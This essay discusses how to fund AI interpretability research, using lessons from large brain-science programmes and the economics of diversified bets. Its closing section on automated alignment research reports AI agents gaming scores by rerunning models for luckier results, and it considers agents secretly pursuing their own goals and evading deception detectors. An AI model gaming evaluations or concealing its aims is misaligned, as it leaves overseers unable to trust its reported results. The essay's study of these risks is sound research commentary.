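*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argued that neuroscientists should test their methods on artificial networks instead of chips. The networks resemble brains more closely, and nobody knows beforehand how a trained one works. Lindsay saw this lack of knowledge as an advantage, because researchers who already know the answer may wrongly credit their method with finding it. Neuroscientists have long treated a cell that responds strongly to one thing as important, but such tests had already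 cast doubt on this idea by showing that networks with many such units sometimes perform worse.

The chip study and Lindsay's reply both suggest that with full access to a system, researchers can no longer blame missing data for failing to understand it, but they may still fail. "The recording technology was never the only bottleneck," Lindsay wrote. Five lessons from the brain programmes look relevant to funders of interpretability, and full access to AI models affects each of them differently.

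### Goals that a programme can fail

Markram promised a result by a set date but included few tests of progress along the way, whereas the planners of the BRAIN Initiative and the founders of the IBL set targets specific enough to show whether they had failed. Such tests are much easier to run on AI models. Lindsay recommends analysing a network, forming a hypothesis about how it works, and designing the experiment most likely to expose an error in that hypothesis. Researchers can usually run that experiment on a model, but it is often impossible in a brain.

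A wrong explanation can be as satisfying as a right one. The "satisfying insight" that Anthropic's researchers counted in their circuit-tracing work is the kind of measure Lindsay warns about. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) draws a related lesson from the chip study and calls for formal definitions, so that people who claim to have reverse-engineered a circuit make predictions clear enough to be proved wrong.

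Researchers risk losing sight of the question a target was meant to help answer. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues suspected that neuroscientists were replacing hard questions, usually without noticing, with easier ones that new instruments could answer. Google DeepMind's early work on autoencoder error was a similar case.

Accurate predictions can mislead in the same way. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes AI models trained on simulated orbits. The models predicted the orbits very well but failed at related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned Newton's laws. They would still have met the goal of a programme that aimed only for predictive accuracy.

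This lesson still carries over, and it applies more strongly to AI models than to brains because researchers have fewer reasons not to run the test. But the goal has to test an explanation. For example, a funder could ask a team to predict how altering particular parts of a model will change its behavior. The team should also have to beat a simple guess, because answering "no effect" every time can score well when that is usually the right answer, as it was in the fly feeding experiment.

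### One vision or several

Some of the Human Brain Project's best work did not depend on its central simulation, which is a good reason not to rely on a single plan. The history of interpretability provides another reason. In 2015, researchers began generating pictures that strongly activate a single neuron in an image model. Some showed recognisable things, such as whiskers. In 2021, Olah counted the technique among the field's advantages because everything in the picture is there to make the neuron more active. But AI Frontiers notes that typical pictures are hard to interpret. Committing a ten-year programme to this technique in 2015 would probably have been a mistake.

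The IBL is the main counterexample, since its laboratories followed a single plan and finished their map. They would have learned much less about reproducibility if each had chosen its own task. Funders can also spread money so thinly that no project can meet its goals.

Spreading money across several projects can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose a funder can pay for either one large project with a 10% chance of success or ten small projects with a 10% chance each. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. If the small projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

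That comparison favors the small projects, because it assumes that each is as likely to succeed as the large one with a tenth of the money. But even if each had only a little over a 1% chance, the ten together would be as likely to produce a success as the large project.

Independence matters more. Suppose all ten projects can succeed only if the same assumption is true. In every row below, each project considered alone still has a 10% chance of success.

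| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each project's chance if it is true | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the ten projects amount to one bet, so they no longer have an advantage over a single project. If their shared assumption has only an 8% chance of being true, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is at most 8%. A single project with a 10% chance that doesn't rely on that assumption would then be the better choice.

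Interpretability funders could easily mistake different methods for independent bets. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs all depend heavily on the idea that a model's activity divides into features a person can understand. AI Frontiers points out that nobody has shown this to be true of AI reasoning in general. Five laboratories improving autoencoders in different ways would therefore not be five independent bets. A funder who wanted independence would also support people who study a model's behaviour without naming its features, and people who train models to be simpler from the start.

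Ten small projects can also be a worse bet than one large one if a tenth of the budget is too little for serious work. Each small project might then have only a 0.5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 5%, half that of the large project. Nobody could have split the $100 million MICrONS programme into ten complete maps of mouse cortex at $10 million each.

In The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, a former manager of MICrONS proposes a private institute to study biological and artificial intelligence, which would need at least $1 billion to start. That scale may be right for mapping brains, which takes microscopes and large teams. But interpretability researchers have produced useful results in small groups, and they can do a great deal with open models, which cost nothing to copy. They need large sums mainly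 when they train their own models or run experiments on very large ones.

The calculation also assumes that one success is enough. This makes sense if the successful team publishes a method that others can use. If a company keeps the method secret, only its own models benefit. The assumption fails if the goal needs every part to work, as a simulated brain would.

Funders should therefore support projects that rest on different assumptions, which is harder than spreading money across different laboratories. Where the work has a high minimum cost, they should also accept funding fewer projects.

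### Tools before a full account

The fly brain simulation depended on a wiring map that nobody had when the Human Brain Project began. By analogy, interpretability researchers should wait for better instruments before attempting a complete account of a model.

The analogy is weaker than it looks because AI models already have equivalents of the microscope and the connectome. The chip study suggests that more recordings would add little. Krakauer and colleagues also reject the idea that good enough tools will produce an explanation. They repeat a remark by the vision scientist David Marr, who compared studying perception through neurons to studying a bird's flight through its feathers. They want researchers to start with careful experiments on behaviour, break the behaviour down into component processes, and only then look for those processes in the brain.

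Their best example is the roundworm, whose wiring biologists have long known but whose behaviour they still can't fully explain. The fly simulation, which appeared seven years after their article, slightly weakens this argument but also supports part of it, because the researchers began with a well-studied behaviour.

When a company replaces an AI model, a full account of the old model loses much of its practical value, but a good method may work on the new one. This advantage is specific to AI and favours spending on methods, although researchers still have to show that the methods transfer.

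This lesson carries over only in part. Interpretability researchers need analysis software, models with planted faults to practise on, and a way to run experiments on large models without owning them. But they can try to explain something completely before they have these. If somebody fully explained a small model, as Leo Gao hopes to do with GPT-1, that model would itself be a tool, because other researchers could check their methods against the explanation.

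### Planning with critics

NIH's working group consulted neuroscientists for 14 months before most of the BRAIN Initiative's money was committed. A funder planning a similar consultation on interpretability would know which critics to invite, because Dan Hendrycks, Neel Nanda and Gao have argued their positions in public.

There is some evidence that such discussions help. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Four people scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on the preferences they held with strong confidence. The comparison was between people from different pairs, so the rise isn't simply the result of partners persuading each other. Some of it probably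 comes from leaving out the less confident judgments, and agreement doesn't show that the judgments are correct.

The transcripts also showed that some disagreements had ordinary causes, such as someone misreading the proposal. A secret jury has fewer chances to discover such mistakes.

The main difficulty is speed, because AI companies may replace their leading models several times in 14 months. Secrecy is another difficulty, since a company might reasonably refuse to publish a detector for deceptive behaviour if others could use the details to train models that avoid it. The Graphene Flagship also showed that openness isn't always necessary to avoid conflict.

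On balance the lesson holds, but the consultation could be shorter. A funder could publish a draft plan, give critics a few weeks to respond, and ask them what result would convince them that the programme had failed. Critics could help choose the tests even if a company kept some details of its methods private. Consulting them would be worthwhile even if it only improved the plan.

### Money that outlasts a cycle

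The fall in the BRAIN Initiative's budget shows the danger of relying on temporary money. The fly connectome might also not exist if one of its three funders had withdrawn. According to The Transmitter, the project needed all three, and they had not planned it together. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus took the images, MICrONS developed the mapping tools, and the BRAIN Initiative supported the data analysis.

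The former MICrONS manager would solve this with private money. The programme's researchers founded 12 companies, which raised $170 million, and investors in them have so far made sales worth $350 million. The proposed institute would keep a stake in companies like these and support itself within a decade. It would then depend on investors instead of Congress, and interpretability research already depends on companies that can withdraw their support at short notice. A fall in AI share prices could cut the institute's income and its donors' wealth at the same time.

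Long-term funding can also prolong a bad plan. Interpretability changes quickly, so it is useful for researchers to be able to change course. Google DeepMind moved its team away from sparse autoencoders within months of disappointing results. Researchers with a ten-year grant to improve autoencoders might have felt obliged to continue.

Funders can avoid much of this conflict by funding staff and infrastructure for longer than particular methods. Engineers, shared computing and archives need money for five or ten years, since people leave when their contracts are uncertain and data becomes useless if nobody maintains it. Particular methods need funding for perhaps a year or two at a time, with renewal depending on tests agreed at the start. An independent programme would also need a lasting right to examine leading models, which money alone does not secure.

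### When AI agents do the research

The brain programmes paid mostly for human work, but AI agents now do some of the same kind of work in AI safety at a small fraction of the price. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The agents outperformed human researchers, a result Anthropic announced in *Automated Alignment Researchers* in April 2026.

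*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, followed in August. It covered ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get past safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. The agents could see what the others had tried.

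The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults, from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding training, and the humans earned $150. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $128.

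The comparison somewhat favored the agents. The humans could not see their scores and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have been lucky. Anthropic also says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' abilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the study's check because they were within the margin of error, so the check could rule out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

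Still, the best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This kind of research has become cheap for faults that a program can score.

None of the ten tasks was an interpretability task, so the result applies to the field only where researchers have a similar score. Researchers in pragmatic interpretability often have one. For example, agents can look for a planted fault, and Anthropic's agents have already found one using written descriptions of a model's activity. The result is harder to apply to ambitious interpretability because researchers still disagree about how to score understanding. If a funder gave a thousand agents the goal of reducing an autoencoder's error, the agents would probably succeed, but nobody would know whether the reduction mattered. Automating research therefore makes it more important to choose goals that test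 explanations.

Agents don't automatically provide independent bets either. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery shared one basic approach, and 95% of those for reducing power-seeking shared another. The agents had read the same papers and could copy one another's successes. Starting five agents from five different human ideas did not improve the results. When the researchers accepted only methods that another AI model judged novel, the winning methods became more unusual. In open-ended tests, the unusual method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery. A funder who wants variety from agents will have to require it and accept some weaker results.

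The agents still have trouble choosing what to work on. TASTE asked AI models to pick the better proposal in 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. Its score rose to 69% when the two proposals addressed different questions.

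A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the humans nor the model had a proper chance, because the humans seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model used little computing power and no web search. The labels are also opinions rather than results, because nobody carried out the proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, built from 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. It relies on reviewers' soundness scores, so it also measures agreement with experts.

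If these findings hold for interpretability, a programme will spend a smaller share of its budget on running experiments and a larger share on choosing and checking them. NIH could let much of the checking happen at the ordinary pace of science, because a laboratory might need years to produce one result. An interpretability programme could produce hundreds of results in a week, so it would need people to decide which ones to check.

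A programme that uses AI agents would also have to decide how far to trust them. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and the study used none of the 39 as a final result. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists transparency among the areas that automated experiments could advance, then considers what changes if the agents are secretly pursuing their own goals. The problem is especially awkward in interpretability, because a programme might use one copy of a model to find out whether another copy is deceptive. People would then need a test whose answer the agent could neither see nor alter.
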